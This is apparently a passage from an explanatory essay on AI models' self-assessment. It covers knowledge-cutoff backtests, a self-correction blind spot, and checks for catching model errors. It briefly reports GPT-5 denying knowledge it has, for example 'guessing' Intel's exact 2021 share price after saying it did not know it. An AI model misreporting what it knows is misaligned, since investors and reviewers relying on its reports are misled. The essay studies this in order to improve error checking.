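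The timing of a user's question may therefore matter as much as how she asks it. For the Sonnet models, estimates made early in the task or after submission flagged errors better than those made late in the task. Similarly, in the debates, models grew more confident as they gave more speeches. The newest models in these experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, so current agents may behave differently.

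### Knowing what one knows about the past

A model can also mislead its user by denying knowledge that it has. Investors often backtest a forecasting method, meaning they test it on past periods. Backtesting a language model is fair only if the model doesn't already know what happened, and some researchers rely on the model's own report to check this. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested such reports using 2,226 facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026, such as share prices and inflation rates.

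In one prompt, the model had to choose the right value for each fact from three or four options. In another, it had to choose both a value and a statement that it knew the value or was guessing. GPT-5 chose the right value 76% of the time but claimed to know only 38% of the values.

These two figures cover different sets of facts, however. The first leaves out facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. The published results imply that GPT-5 claimed to know about 45% of the remaining 1,340 facts, so the gap is somewhat smaller than it looks. When GPT-5 claimed to know a value, its answer was correct 95% of the time. When it claimed not to know, its answer was still correct 61% of the time, compared with about 27% for guessing.

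This is a cautious but useful way to flag errors. By the same figures, GPT-5 marked as unknown about nine in ten of the values it got wrong, but also about 44% of the values it got right. A reviewer would read about 2.6 flagged answers for each error caught.

Those right answers are a problem for a backtest. Suppose an investor removes every fact that GPT-5 claims to know and treats its answers to the rest as forecasts. It would be right 75% of the time on facts from the period its knowledge covers, compared with 33% on later facts. The investor would mistake memory for forecasting skill. For example, GPT-5 said it did not know Intel's closing share price for January 2021 and then "guessed" the correct $55.51.

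Part of this underclaiming may come from what "know" means. Someone who can pick the right price from four options might reasonably say she doesn't know it, especially if she is only 60% sure. GPT-5 underclaimed most on share prices, where it was right 59% of the time but claimed to know only 5% of the values. If asked for a numerical rating, it might have rated these answers as more likely to be correct than guesses.

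Other models overestimated their knowledge. Two small Qwen models claimed to know about 70% of the values but got only 36% to 37% right. Llama 3.3 70B did no better than chance on facts from after mid-2021, but claimed to know facts from as late as early 2023. Qian and colleagues therefore recommend finding where a model's knowledge ends by testing it on facts with known dates instead of asking it.

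Researchers also try to prevent the problem by telling a model to answer as if it were an earlier date. This cut the rate at which GPT-5 claimed to already know the outcome from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. As with the models that played a layman, the instruction changed what the model reported about its knowledge but not the knowledge itself.

### Errors in a model's own text

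Many systems ask a model to review its work before a person sees it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models correct an error less often when it appears in their own text. He inserted the same error, such as 3 as the answer to 1 + 1, either into the user's message or into the model's own response. The model then continued from there. His measure of the difference is

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{share corrected in the model's response}}{\text{share corrected in the user's message}}$$

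A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its correction rate drops when the same errors appear in its own response instead of the user's message. A model that corrects 80% of the errors in the user's message and 28% in its own response has a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5% for 14 open models that don't reason before answering, and Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41%. Reasoning models had small blind spots, and some corrected errors in their own text more often than in the user's.

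The two conditions differ both in who seems to have made the error and in whether the model is expected to continue, since a user's message calls for a reply but a response that already contains an answer can end there. Tsui acknowledges that his design can't separate the effects of these two differences. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%, which suggests that many of the models could have corrected the error if they had kept going. But every answer in these tests was wrong, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

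The effect was much smaller for errors that models had made themselves. When Tsui presented these as someone else's, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. At those rates, the imaginary model would catch between two and five of its 50 unflagged errors if it were shown them again as another person's work. Tsui treats the figures as a lower bound on how many errors a model has the knowledge to catch. They still suggest that most of these errors go uncaught because the model doesn't recognise them, whoever seems to have made them. This fits with MetaLoop, in which highly accurate models routinely approved their own errors.

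### What other checks add

Training can improve a model's confidence reports, but the gains carry over only partly to new subjects, and most users can't retrain the model. The alternatives below don't require retraining.

| Check | What it adds | What it costs | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | How much the answer varies | A full run for each sample | Errors that recur in every run |
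| Classifier on reasoning text | Signs of doubt missing from the rating | Marked answers to learn from | Errors with fluent reasoning |
| Classifier on internal states | Information the report leaves out | Marked answers and access to the model's internals | Firmly held false beliefs |
| Second model | Knowledge the first model lacks | A second run | Errors that both models make |
| Richer self-assessment | Other ratings from the same model | A few more words of output | Errors on tasks that seem easy |
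| Tests or sources | Evidence from outside the model | Tests to write or sources to search | Whatever the tests or sources don't cover |

Repeated sampling works well for catching errors that a model makes inconsistently. If a model gives a particular wrong answer in 60% of its runs, the chance that it gives that answer five times in a row is only 8%. If it does so in 97% of its runs, the chance is 86%, so sampling five times will usually make the error look more trustworthy. Repeatedly asking the model to judge itself adds less, since even 20 repetitions gave only a modest signal in Moran and Whiting's test.

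Classifiers can pick up hints that a model's final judgement doesn't reflect. Moran and Whiting trained a very simple one on features of the question and of the model's written reasoning about whether it could answer, including counts of words such as "maybe", "wait" and "stuck". On legal questions, its AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.47 for the model's own judgement. But a classifier given only the question scored 0.66, so much of the gain came from learning which questions were hard.

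The simple classifier also beat the model's judgement on competition mathematics (0.70 against 0.63), but it did worse on olympiad problems and scientific programming. For programming, a classifier that read both the question and the attempted solution scored 0.86, against 0.59 for the model's own judgement. So it seems worth waiting for the attempt before judging reliability, where that is practical. Classifiers that read the model's internal states can find information that doesn't appear in the text, but only people with access to those states can use them, and what the classifiers learn may not carry over from one kind of task to another.

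A second model would be an excellent check on the first if models made their mistakes independently. Suppose each model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a reviewer reads every answer on which they disagree. If their errors are independent, the second model will be right on about 90 of the questions the first got wrong, and wrong on about 90 the first got right. The reviewer would read about 180 answers and catch about 90 of the first model's errors. If the models instead share 60 errors, giving the same wrong answer each time, the reviewer would read 80 answers and catch only 40 errors.

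That is still only two readings per error, fewer than the 3.7 from self-flagging. But the 60 errors that both models make now look safer, because the models agree on them. The evidence on shared difficulty suggests that such errors are common, particularly on factual questions that are hard for every model. A second model with different training data or tools should therefore help more than another general chat model.

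Of the options, asking models to rate more than their confidence takes the fewest resources. In *Beyond Confidence*, 12 models answered questions from 38 kinds of task and then rated several things besides confidence, including how much effort the task took and their ability to do it. The most informative of these ratings had an AUROC 7 to 10 points higher than confidence did, on average. This slightly overstates the gain, because the researchers picked the best rating for each model after seeing the results. Effort was most often the best guide on reasoning tasks, while confidence and ability did better on factual recall.

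In another test, models considered such ratings before deciding whether to answer hard questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 28% of the time when it had to answer every question. When it could abstain, it was right on 32% of the questions it answered. That rose to 35% when it first considered its confidence, 39% when it considered effort, and 42% when it considered confidence, effort and ability. Some of the improvement may have come from better answers, since the model also thought about the task for longer.

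Gemini 3 Flash gained less than one percentage point from the same reflection. The ratings it gave beforehand were informative, but it hardly ever used them to abstain. For a model like this, it would make more sense to collect the ratings and let a separate program apply the cutoff.

**Tests and sources** are the most direct way to catch confident errors, because the result doesn't depend on how sure the model is. A program that fails a valid test is wrong even if the model was fully confident in it. Search can help with facts in the same way, as it did for GPT-5 in the delegation experiment described earlier. But tests cover only the cases someone thought of, and a model that writes its own tests may build the same misunderstanding into the program and the tests. Many questions also have no test or reliable source.

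Because outside checks are expensive, it makes sense to start with the answers a model flags. But someone also has to check a random sample of the unflagged answers. A reviewer who reads only flagged answers can't tell whether the model flags half of its errors or a tenth, because she never sees the ones it missed. In the first example, 100 random unflagged answers would contain about six errors, enough for a rough estimate. For the more accurate model, she would have to read about 170 unflagged answers to find one error.
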